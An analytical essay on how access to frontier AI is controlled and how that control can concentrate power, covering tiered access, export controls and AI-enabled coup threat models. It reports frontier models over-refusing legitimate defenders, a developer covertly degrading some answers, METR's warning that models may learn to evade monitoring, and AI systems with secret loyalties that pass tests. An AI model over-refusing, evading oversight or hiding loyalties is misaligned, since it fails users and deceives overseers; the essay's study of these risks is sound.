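# Who may use the most advanced AI: access control and the concentration of political and social power

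## How access to advanced AI is controlled

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist at a given time. In 2026 the best known come from a few American companies, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google. A single system can write software, draft contracts and search computer code for security flaws, so many people and institutions want to use it. Access control means deciding who may use a system, which of its capabilities they may use, when and on what conditions, and enforcing those decisions. A gatekeeper is a person or body that can grant, condition or withdraw access. Gatekeepers include developers, governments and the cloud companies whose data centres run the systems.

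### Hosted models and open weights

The model at the core of an AI system is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, which hold what the model learned in training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, so most developers of frontier AI keep the file on servers they control and sell use of the model as a service. Customers type requests into a website or have a program send them through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software use another. Because the company's machines process every request, the company can log or refuse requests, limit how many a customer sends, change the model quickly or switch it off.

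*Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which they can use. A hosted service lets people use the tool while withholding the information. When OpenAI put its GPT-3 models behind an API in 2020, it did so both for commercial reasons and because it feared people would use them to mass-produce disinformation.

A developer can instead publish a model's weights, but cannot then take them back. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), the developer can no longer monitor downloaded copies, enforce rate limits, revoke access, push safety updates, investigate abuse or retire the model. Others can also undo the safety training. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers did this to a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Toh and Jain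 oppose releasing the strongest models for public download, but acknowledge that open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it to neglected languages, audit it independently and depend less on a few suppliers.

Partial releases have a poor record. Instructions for a dual-use technology rarely divide into a safe part and a dangerous part. Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Shevlane observes that users either could not run it at all or found a substitute for the missing code online and then had the complete chatbot.

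### The means of control

Control can begin before a model exists. Training a frontier model, or running one for many customers, takes large numbers of specialised chips, so the governments that license chip exports and the companies that own data centres can restrict who does either. For some years, US export controls had a large gap. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced AI chips, yet could apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries. BIS, the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, had itself advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

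In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance" and adds that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. BIS may lack the authority to impose the rule, since it had earlier asked Congress for a new statute, apparently because it thought it needed one. If the rule holds, it can keep a barred company from doing large-scale work on rented chips, but smaller jobs fall below the threshold, and a customer who passes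 the ownership check may still misuse the computing power.

A developer can release a model in steps, a practice known as staged release. The standard example is GPT-2, a program that wrote coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the larger versions, citing the risks of fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI released the version with 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. During that period, four outside institutions studied the model's misuse, its biases and the detection of its output, some of them under a legal agreement that OpenAI drew up. MIT Technology Review reported at the time that researchers were split over whether the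 approach was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt.

The delay allowed time for study, but its other benefits are unclear. OpenAI monitored public forums and found discussion of misuse but no direct misuse, though Solaiman and colleagues conceded that state-backed groups would be much harder to observe. Students at Brown University built and published a similar model, partly to show that they could. By November others had released larger models, and OpenAI completed its staged release mainly to give later developers a full test case. A staged release cannot stop a rival from building an equivalent model, and it fails if the withheld version leaks. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

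GPT-2 eventually became available on the open internet. With GPT-3, OpenAI kept the weights and approved users one by one, which Shevlane considered an early example of what he called structured access. This approach requires the developer to have two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the system, for what purposes and how. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from altering or rebuilding the model, since a user who can retrain it can remove the use controls. Shevlane said GPT-2 did not qualify as structured access, because a smaller model is worse at everything, harmful or not, and OpenAI could not control the copies it gave out.

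In 2022, Shevlane listed tiered access, which gives different groups of users different models, capabilities or release dates, as a possibility. By late 2026 it was ordinary practice in cybersecurity, where the same skills can be used to find flaws for repair or for attack. OpenAI offers everyone its general models with standard safeguards. Its Daybreak Blue tier gives verified defenders fewer refusals on some of those models, and its Daybreak Red tier gives approved organisations models specialised for security work. Access is restricted further within Red for GPT-6 Cyber, which went first to select customers. OpenAI says this model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, as reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*.

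Anthropic likewise has three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. It works with the US government to review every organisation that applies for the highest tier, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence institute RUSI, traces such tiers back to the release of GPT-2 and calls them the consolidation of an old practice. A supplier's tiers don't restrict anyone who gets a comparable capability elsewhere. RUSI notes that some open-weight models now come close to frontier systems on cyber benchmarks, although the most advanced skill at exploiting flaws is limited to closed models for now.

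Sorting users requires an identity check, which the developer usually runs, sometimes through a cloud company. An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be an adult on a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI may still refuse, even if the applicant has made a purchase or signed a contract. Anthropic also considers whom an applicant ultimately works for, and is more careful when the main customers are military, intelligence or police bodies. These checks exclude anonymous users and make a stolen password far less useful. They establish a user's name and record, but a good record does not rule out a dishonest employee.

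The next form of control is the usage policy, the developer's written rules on what its AI may and may not do for people. For GPT-3, OpenAI sorted uses into those that were generally safe, those it forbade, such as spam, and those it would judge case by case. Written rules can draw distinctions that software struggles to make. For example, OpenAI's current policy on cyber abuse forbids probing a system without its owner's authorisation. The same commands may be part of a paid security test or an illegal intrusion, and nothing in them indicates whether the owner consented. However, a policy on its own stops only people who intend to follow it.

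Developers also restrict use through refusals and filters. They train the model to decline certain requests or have a second program block them. Both methods can let harmful requests through and block legitimate ones. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many legitimate defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models.

If someone gets past these controls, the developer can close their account. This prevents further use, but the user keeps whatever the system has already produced. It also depends on someone noticing the misuse, which is why Anthropic by default requires members of its security programme to let it retain data on their use. Monitoring can also depend on what a cloud company's service supports. Anthropic restricted the programme on Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock did not yet support human review of automated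 safety flags.

Only governments can impose export controls, which can cover finished models as well as chips. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models. The standing rules are narrower. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November rule on rented computing also removed a Biden-era control on the export of model weights, which the government had already said it would not enforce. Export controls work on companies within the government's reach. They cannot retrieve weights already published, and they give foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers. RUSI expects some countries to rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese.

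### Access for governments, evaluators and users

The word "access" covers three different things in these disputes, and a company may be generous with one while it withholds another.

Governments want to examine models for dangers to the state, preferably before anyone else has them. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary preview of up to 30 days before release (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). RUSI objects that a classified threshold determines which models it covers. The European Union's AI Office can also demand documents and evaluate models, but its powers are set out in Articles 91 and 92 of a published law.

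Independent evaluators test whether a system is safe and whether its developer's claims about it are true. They need time and deep access to the system, and have often had little of either. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch, and that the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with early versions of GPT-5.5. More time would not be enough on its own. After examining OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, warned that training may teach a developer's models to evade the monitoring system instead of behaving well, and that nobody can rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI has since agreed to give METR and three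 other evaluators such access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on what each evaluation needs, this can include source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and conversations with the engineers.

Users want the system's output for their own purposes. They don't need to see its inner workings and rarely can. The security professionals in the cyber tiers are also users, even when their work resembles an evaluator's, because they look for flaws in their own or their clients' software rather than in the model.

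### Access and a say in governance

A person can have full use of an AI system without any influence over how its owner runs it. Shevlane, using the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's terms, wrote that someone who receives a technology without restrictions gains the freedom to use it as they like but no power over how others use it. "Democratizing AI" can mean that many people use the technology or that they decide together about its design and deployment. Publishing a model's weights widens use but can undermine joint decision-making, because no common decision binds the people who hold copies.

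Rehak (2025) is more sceptical in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*. He argues that talk of democratization amounts to broad access for businesses, which lease large models while the owners keep control, and that the cost of building such models makes shared control illusory. He compares the models to nuclear power, but this slightly weakens his argument because governments license and inspect nuclear plants without owning them. Shevlane proposes public rules of that sort on who gets access to what.

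The bank JPMorganChase has access to advanced AI but no formal say over the rules for access. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it and other companies an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive security work under an initiative named Project Glasswing (Fortune, 2026). In October, Anthropic redrew its access tiers and assigned Glasswing members to the highest one for its newer models. Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw any grant of access under the new programme, and its published description gives members no vote on the criteria or on who else gets in. JPMorganChase can complain and will probably get a hearing because it is a large customer, but it has no right to one.

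Such a right would cover, among other things, the norms the gatekeeper applies. A norm is a standard of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow, such as the rule against probing a stranger's computer without permission. To enforce a standard is to make people's conduct fit it, by penalizing breaches, withdrawing access or making breaches impossible. A society's moral order is the set of expectations its members share about what people may do, must do and deserve blame for.

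## How control over access becomes power over people

Anthropic can withdraw JPMorganChase's access to its strongest security models, but might never do so. Political philosophers have long argued over whether such an ability counts as power even when no one uses it, mostly with masters, employers and governments in mind. Customers whose gatekeeper treats them well have grounds for complaint only if the unused ability counts as power.

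### Power and arbitrary power

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) distinguishes "power to", the ability to do things, from "power over", the ability to control people. A translator who gets a better AI system gains power to translate more. Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. She can make his life better or worse, change his options, or change what he believes and wants. Lazar measures this power by its degree (how much Alice can affect Bob), its scope (how much of his life she can affect) and its concentration (how many people she can affect). Slight power over each person can add up. In an evenly divided electorate, someone who could shift every voter by a fraction of one per cent might decide the election.

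AI developers have power over their users because they can take away users' options. For example, a developer does this when it blocks its image generator from drawing a celebrity's face. Lazar accepts that such restrictions are partly an attempt to make the system safe, but argues that the developer is also using the system to govern people.

An unused ability counts as power under the republican theory of freedom, which goes back to ancient Rome and defines a free person as someone without a master. The philosopher Philip Pettit, the theory's best-known living defender, said in an interview with Persuasion that the Romans' favourite illustration was a slave with a kind and gentle master. The slave may do as he likes all day, but he remains unfree because he has a master.

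In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines interfering with another's choice as removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by adding a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A person is dominated in a choice if someone else can interfere in it more or less at will. Pettit's modern example is an employer who could fire staff for speaking for or against the government. Even if the employer lets them speak freely at election time, they do so with the employer's permission.

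Power to interfere with others is arbitrary when the people affected cannot contest or check it. A gatekeeper might make only sensible decisions and still have arbitrary power, because nobody could stop it from making bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that republicans think people need protection that would hold even if the powerful changed their minds. Both the intentions and the ownership of a company do change. Lazar's example is Twitter, where new leadership in 2022 showed how quickly a platform's intentions can shift.

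The theory has a well-known difficulty, which philosophers call "cheap domination". If the mere possibility of interference counts as domination, almost everyone dominates everyone else. A class of students could drive their professor out of the room, and any baker could refuse to sell bread. Pettit answers that domination is a serious complaint only when it involves power over the "basic liberties", the choices that matter most for living well in a particular society, such as communicating, managing one's own affairs, getting material resources and making contracts. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. This protection need not always come from law, since the prospect of public disapproval is enough to restrain some powerful people.

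By this test, a developer that refuses to draw a celebrity hardly dominates anyone. The case is different for a small software firm that can't win work without a frontier model, or a hospital that needs one to find flaws in its network before criminals do. Pettit says the list of basic liberties changes with technology, so the same refusal could become more serious as ordinary life depends more on AI.

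### The argument, premise by premise

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one wants, including against other people's resistance. They list uneven access to advanced AI as one way to acquire it. The reasoning from access to power has five steps:

1. Frontier AI gives its users a large advantage over rivals who lack it.
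2. Suppliers or governments can exclude people from it.
3. Only a few actors are in a position to do this.
4. The substitutes are worse.
5. Those few actors can therefore make others comply with their wishes in return for access.

The size of the advantage depends on whether the user has an opponent. In the May 2026 essay *Cut Off*, Leicht argues that business rivals, and attackers and defenders in computer security, need the best AI available, not just good AI. That is plausible where one side's gain is the other's loss, but much less so for a school that uses AI to write timetables. Stead and Hobbs point out that the advantage can also depend on what else the user has. A government that combines AI with a large security service can repress people in ways that a private customer with the same model can't. They also describe a developer that sells its AI to everyone and still captures nearly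 all the economic benefit, so wide access does not by itself prevent a concentration of power.

Exclusion clearly works for hosted models, because the developer can close an account. But it can affect more people than intended. CEPA reports that when the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals, the company could not separate them from its other users and cut off everybody. Exclusion can also come too late to prevent distillation, in which a customer collects a model's answers and uses them to train a cheaper model. Closing the customer's account stops further collection but doesn't undo the training.

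Few actors can deny others access to advanced AI, particularly further down the supply chain. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. *Digital Disintegration*, an article on technology blocs, uses the term "digital warlords" for the handful of firms that decide who may use advanced AI and on what terms. CFR's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* (2026) describes smaller countries struggling with American and Chinese firms just to get commercial-grade AI products within their borders.

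When several companies offer advanced AI, no single one controls all access. A bank that Anthropic turned away could try OpenAI or Google. Philosophers distinguish between people who could in theory gang up on someone and people who have organised to do so, or are about to, and only the second group dominates. Developers that compete for customers usually aren't organised like this, but a government order or an agreement among themselves could make them act together. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says regulators should not let the companies form "a safety cartel".

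Even if all this is true, it does not follow that a gatekeeper can demand whatever it likes. Suppose a frontier model is worth $10 million a year to a company, the best substitute is worth $8 million, and switching would cost $1 million in the first year. The company loses $3 million if the gatekeeper cuts it off. It will therefore accept conditions that cost it up to $3 million and walk away from anything more expensive. In general:

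*most the gatekeeper can extract = value of access − value of the best substitute + cost of switching*

The threat must also be believable. A developer that cuts off a large customer loses the revenue, so large customers can bargain in a way that small ones mostly can't. A government loses little revenue. But when Washington shows that access can disappear overnight, according to Lawfare, every foreign government and business learns that depending on American AI is a risk and starts looking elsewhere. They spend money to make switching easier and the substitute better, which weakens the next threat. CNAS (2026) finds that many countries are already building their own AI in case the United States restricts access or uses their dependence as leverage.

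The calculation leaves out part of Pettit's complaint. A gatekeeper who could extract at most $3 million but extracts nothing still has some power to interfere at will. The calculation also measures every loss in money, and a person who complies by keeping quiet about politics has lost something that is hard to measure that way.

### Four channels, and the theory of chokepoints

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how states gain this kind of leverage from global economic networks and use it to coerce one another. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs. A bank that wants to send payment instructions abroad joins the messaging system that most other banks use, which makes the system more useful to the next bank. SWIFT, which became the dominant system, connected about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by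 2016. The banks that founded it wanted cheap, secure messaging and did not plan to coerce anyone.

A state with legal authority over a hub can cut adversaries off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. Both require suitable domestic laws and institutions. In 2019, Farrell and Newman judged that the United States and its allies could do both with financial messaging. With the internet, they judged that the United States could collect information but lacked the domestic institutions to cut other countries off. Farrell and Newman wrote about states, but the definition of weaponized interdependence in Drezner's *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2020) covers any actor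 that can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, which would include a company.

AI models fit the theory imperfectly. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, but a programmer gains little when other programmers use the same model. Farrell and Newman exclude from their theory goods that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. Chips and cloud computing are closer to the hubs they describe, because a handful of firms supply nearly everyone and a new supplier would need years and a lot of money to replace them. The June 2026 order suggests that export controls give the United States a legal means of cutting foreigners off from AI that it did not have for the internet.

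SWIFT is also an early example of a gatekeeper that had to answer to a regulator. It refused to admit La Poste, the French postal service, because La Poste was not a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission concluded that SWIFT had a monopoly and had to follow an open-access model. This made SWIFT's power over applicants less arbitrary, but it also increased the number of institutions that depended on SWIFT.

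Control over access to AI can affect people in four ways. The most obvious is the chokepoint effect, or withholding access. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was blocking allied countries from the most powerful models and judging allies by how much they could help America win the AI race. Such allies have a reason to help even before US officials ask them to.

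A gatekeeper can also sell a product widely and keep its best capability for itself. According to the newsletter article *One Fable Was Capped. Thousands Will Bloom*, Anthropic disclosed that it had invisibly intervened in some requests to its Fable model about developing frontier AI, and later apologised. If such an intervention weakens the answer, the developer can use the model's full ability to build its next model, while customers who want to build a competing one cannot. Customers who don't know about the intervention can't object or go elsewhere. On Pettit's account, they are still subject to the developer's power, since people can be dominated and find out only afterwards. In an extreme case, exclusive capability might help a small group seize control of a state.

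Attaching conditions to access is subtler than denying it. Lazar gives the example of the contact-tracing apps that governments wanted during the COVID-19 pandemic. The apps could work properly on most phones only with a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple had developed. The two companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not support health authorities' manual contact tracing. That may have been the right balance, but Lazar objects that the companies decided it for everyone, when the public health authorities of democratic countries should have done so. A health ministry that builds a service on a hosted AI model would be in a similar position whenever the developer changed its usage policy.

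The last channel is the panopticon effect, which means observing what users do. Anthropic retains data on members of its security programme to help it catch misuse, but a security team's requests could also reveal which of the team's own systems it considers weak. Before the First World War, the British government learned a great deal about the movement of strategic goods because London was the centre of trade, finance and insurance. A company that hosts AI for thousands of firms could similarly learn about their plans, and a government with authority over the company might demand the records.

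Farrell and Newman have since become less sure that the United States will keep the upper hand. Their article "The Weaponized World Economy", which Farrell summarises in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, argues that America must prepare for a world in which other powers have chokepoints too. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had acknowledged one of these when he said China had "cornered the market" for rare earths. If a country withholds AI from others, they may be able to withhold something it needs, such as rare earths.

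### Why access may become more selective

So far, most people can buy access to most models. Leicht argues that this will not last, because security concerns, scarce computing power and the interests of the US government will together limit who can use the most advanced ones.

Leicht's argument about security starts with Anthropic's limited release of its security model Mythos. When OpenAI also restricted its comparable model, Leicht took this as evidence that such limits were not a one-off or a marketing trick. A developer with a dangerous model has good reason to give it to defenders first, then to customers it trusts, and to everyone else only when the model is no longer the best. Distillation gives developers a commercial reason for the same caution. Leicht cites reports that "fast followers" such as China's DeepSeek, which he puts six to nine months behind the frontier, owe part of their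 success to distillation. A developer that has only six months to earn back its research costs will want to know who its customers are.

The second pressure comes from the cost of running the models. A software company wants every customer it can get, because selling one more copy of a word processor costs it almost nothing. But each additional user of a frontier model needs scarce chips, which the developer may have to take from another user. In Leicht's account, Anthropic was so short of computing power that it sought deals for data centres with spare capacity, including one belonging to its rival xAI. Efficiency improvements make this year's capability cheap next year, but by then there is a new frontier, and Leicht says the newest capability has been getting more expensive for years. When supply is short, a developer can easily leave customers in small markets with awkward regulations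 until last.

Governments have their own interests in controlling access. Leicht imagines that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, holds a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about. It would want to learn which of them a new model can find, so that it could use those flaws before anyone repairs them. He expects a government that starts by controlling access for security reasons to eventually use that control in trade talks and other disputes, since the Trump administration already uses its forms of leverage together. He also thinks American firms might get priority access to American AI. Congress had recently considered a similar proposal for chips, the GAIN Act.

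Leicht combines the three in a forecast. A new model will go first to the security services, then to trusted American defenders and a few foreign ones, and finally to firms that have passed strict identity checks. Everyone else will get a restricted product, such as a chatbot, with limited usage. By the time the public has something like full access, the next model will already be going through the same stages.

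Parts of Leicht's forecast have held up. The cyber tiers that OpenAI and Anthropic now run look much like the middle of his sequence, and the government has taken a formal interest in models before release. However, both companies restrict particular skills more tightly than whole models. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* predicts a milder outcome than Leicht does, with broad access below the frontier and more selective access at the top, because American firms need customers around the world. Leicht's claim about distillation is uncertain. He acknowledges that many employees of frontier developers think they could deal with it through usage rules and monitoring. If they are right, distillation would be a poor reason to turn away ordinary customers.

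### Substitutes and competition

The main objection to this argument is that people who can't get the best model can use another that is nearly as good. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated in September 2026 that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware. The open-weight models are also cheaper to run.

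Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Rohozinski notes in *Sovereignty by Download* that Kimi K2.6, a free model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, briefly led the open-weight ranking of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in April 2026. He contrasts the model with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which is a little misleading because an open-weight ranking excludes those closed systems. Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3, in July.

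Some customers can and do switch to other models. Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. This probably overstates their share of the wider market, because people use a routing service so they can switch, and large companies that buy directly from OpenAI don't appear in the figures.

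Closed developers also compete with one another. Von Thun told Tom's Hardware that they "don't have huge moats", despite all their users. Ito (2026), in *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US*, argues that being able to evaluate, select and combine many models will be a greater advantage than owning one. Just Security argues that the chokepoint approach belongs to a time when the United States led and others followed. Innovation now appears in Shenzhen, Seoul, Bangalore and Munich as well as in Silicon Valley, so there is no single point at which to control access.

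These points greatly reduce what any one developer can demand from an ordinary customer, but they are weaker in several other cases. A four-month average can hide a longer gap in a particular skill, such as exploiting software flaws, where RUSI found closed models still ahead. The estimate also compares only models that people can use. Developers may have better models that they have not released, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and their ability to keep a capability to themselves depends on the gap between those models and the ones the public has.

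Access controls can also widen the gap between leaders and followers. If Leicht is right that the followers learn partly by distilling the leaders' models, stricter access would slow them down and make the substitutes worse. Developers have a commercial motive to want this. OpenAI reportedly supports a bipartisan effort in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that American developers have both real safety concerns and commercial anxiety, which seems fair. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each contributes.

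Users of open-weight models can still depend on a gatekeeper. A small model may run on a laptop, but a company that wants to run one of the largest models for thousands of employees needs advanced chips or rented computing, which few firms supply. If it rents, it depends on a cloud provider instead of the model's developer. This may be an improvement, because the provider did not write the model's usage policy and cannot change how the downloaded copy behaves, but the provider can still close the company's account.

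In the nineteenth century, American labour reformers argued that a worker who could leave any particular employer was still not free if he had to work for one employer or another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an argument for "structural domination". The same argument could apply to customers who must choose among closed AI developers. Defenders of competition can reply that employers treat workers better when they must compete for them, and that AI developers should treat customers better for the same reason. The reply works as long as the developers set different terms. If they all adopt the same restriction, or if one government imposes it on all of them, a customer cannot escape it by moving from one American supplier to another. Ito's strategy of combining many models protects a user against a government only if some of the models are beyond that government's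 reach.

### What a lag of a few months is worth

Four months sounds short. One way to give it a size is to look at the length of task that AI systems can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need and "complete" means succeeding in half of the attempts. Suppose this length doubles every four months, and that a follower reaches each level some months after the leader. The leader's advantage is then:

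*factor = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)*

If the leader can complete tasks of 16 hours, the follower's position is as follows.

| Follower's lag | Leader's advantage | Follower's task length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 11.3 hours |
| 4 months | 2 times | 8 hours |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 5.7 hours |
| 9 months | 4.8 times | 3.4 hours |
| 12 months | 8 times | 2 hours |

With the gap Mozilla estimates, the leader can complete tasks slightly more than twice as long as a follower can, and with Leicht's gap of six to nine months, about 3 to 5 times as long. These ratios depend on the pace of progress. If task length doubled every seven months instead, the ratio would be 3.3 for a lag of a year and only 1.5 for a lag of four months. If the lag stays the same, the ratio does too, but the difference in hours keeps growing. Four months later, the leader in the example can complete 32-hour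 tasks and a follower four months behind can complete 16-hour tasks, so the difference has grown from 8 hours to 16.

These factors do not measure power. A model that completes tasks twice as long is not worth twice as much to most people, because someone using the weaker model can often split a 16-hour job into two 8-hour jobs and check the work in between, which takes some extra time. A model that succeeds in only half of its attempts is also too unreliable for many purposes, so the ability to do the longest tasks may be of little use to either side. Power over people also requires that they depend on the leader, and task length has no direct connection with that, since a developer could be a year ahead in a skill that nobody needs.

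A small lead matters most when whoever finishes first gets the whole benefit, and finding software flaws is the clearest case. An attacker who finds a flaw first can break in before the owner knows about it, and may keep the stolen data, or a hidden way back in, long after others catch up. A defender who finds it first can repair it before the attacker has an equally good model. With a four-month lag, the side with the better model has four months to search for flaws that the other side's model cannot find. A defender may lose this advantage if the software's owners take longer than four months to install the repairs.

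This applies only to flaws that require the better model to find. The June 2026 order arose from a method of bypassing the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. In a statement quoted in Zvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude*, Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, exclusive access to Fable gave nobody an advantage in finding those flaws.

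In most office work a few months matter much less, because a better model adds little once the current one is good enough for the job. A law firm that drafts routine contracts with a model from last spring may be slightly slower than its competitors, and it can catch up when the newer model arrives. The exception is work in which early gains produce further gains. Stead and Hobbs warn that a developer or country could build up a lead gradually, with each advantage reinforcing the next, or gain it suddenly if its AI systems became able to improve themselves. Followers would then fall further behind, and the table would understate the leader's advantage because it is based on a constant lag.

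## Exclusive access and the seizure of power

An actor far enough ahead might not need to bargain over access, because it could keep its best AI to itself and use it to take control of a state, or even of the world's long-term future. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI would let a very small group, or one person, stage a coup even in an established democracy. They mean future systems that can do most of the work of an army and a government better than people can.

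### The need for other people

A dictator needs police officers to arrest opponents, clerks to keep lists of them, and workers to pay the taxes that fund both. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball describes the modern state as the product of a long bargain between rulers, owners of capital and everyone else, which rulers accepted because they could not govern without people's cooperation. Ball leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies should adapt to AI, though he writes that the views are his own. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have also relied on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could depose them, and that company leaders have relied on boards and senior executives.

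Needing many people makes a plot hard to carry out. Suppose a plotter must recruit *n* people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm, whatever the others do. Then:

*chance that nobody raises the alarm = 0.99ⁿ*

The chance is about 0.004% with 1,000 recruits, 37% with 100 and 90% with 10. These figures assume that recruits decide independently, but many real soldiers wait to see which side is winning. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power because the plotters persuaded other forces to stand aside. But the plotters still needed those battalions, and coups almost never happen in mature democracies.

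AI could do the work of the people whom someone seizing power would otherwise have to recruit. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. According to 80,000 Hours, someone with a large enough AI workforce could attempt projects of that size without persuading a large human workforce that the goal was acceptable. Ball adds that a state could collect its revenue from the output of data centres instead of from people's work. Strikes, desertion and refusal to pay tax would then do a ruler much less harm.

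People could lose influence in this way without anyone plotting against them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. As machines replace people, institutions have less reason to serve human interests, and those that insist on human involvement lose ground to those that don't. In the argument about coups, someone wants to exploit this change and might act long before it is complete.

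### What exclusive access adds

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors. The first is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. A president or general could replace human staff with systems trained to obey that person, even when an order is illegal. The second is secret loyalty, in which someone at a developer builds systems that pass every test but later act for someone who secretly controls them. The third is exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in areas such as hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion.

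80,000 Hours describes two ways AI loyalty could produce a coup. If military AI answered to an official instead of the rule of law, that official could order it to take over. A secret loyalty could also lead to a coup, though more slowly, because AI systems that help build their successors could pass the loyalty on until the military used one of them.

When machines are loyal to someone plotting to seize power, that person's exclusive access to the most advanced AI limits what everyone else can do about it. If a president had a police force of loyal robots, but the legislature, the courts and the opposition had AI as good as the president's, they could use it to look for flaws in the robots' software, trace suspicious orders or organise resistance. If only the president had such AI, they would have to do all this with weaker tools. Secret loyalties also become harder to find, because auditors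 may be using a much less capable system than the one they are examining.

Exclusive access could also let people with no public office or troops seize power. A company with a large enough lead in hacking could take over many military systems at once, even if it had never sold the military anything. It would still need its own AI to carry out the attack, so a model that refused to help would be an obstacle.

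The cyber tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic are far from exclusive, because many vetted organisations have access and the two companies compete to supply them. A more dangerous kind of exclusivity could arise inside a developer, where employees can use a model before anyone outside has it. If a few executives could run that model without logs or safeguards, they would have access that even their colleagues lacked. Outsiders who saw the company's published tiers could still be unaware of this access.

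### One set of estimates

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous article published in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This outcome is harder to bring about than a coup, because someone who seizes one country still faces all the others. 80,000 Hours likewise treats a successful power grab over one institution as only a possible step towards control of the world's important decisions.

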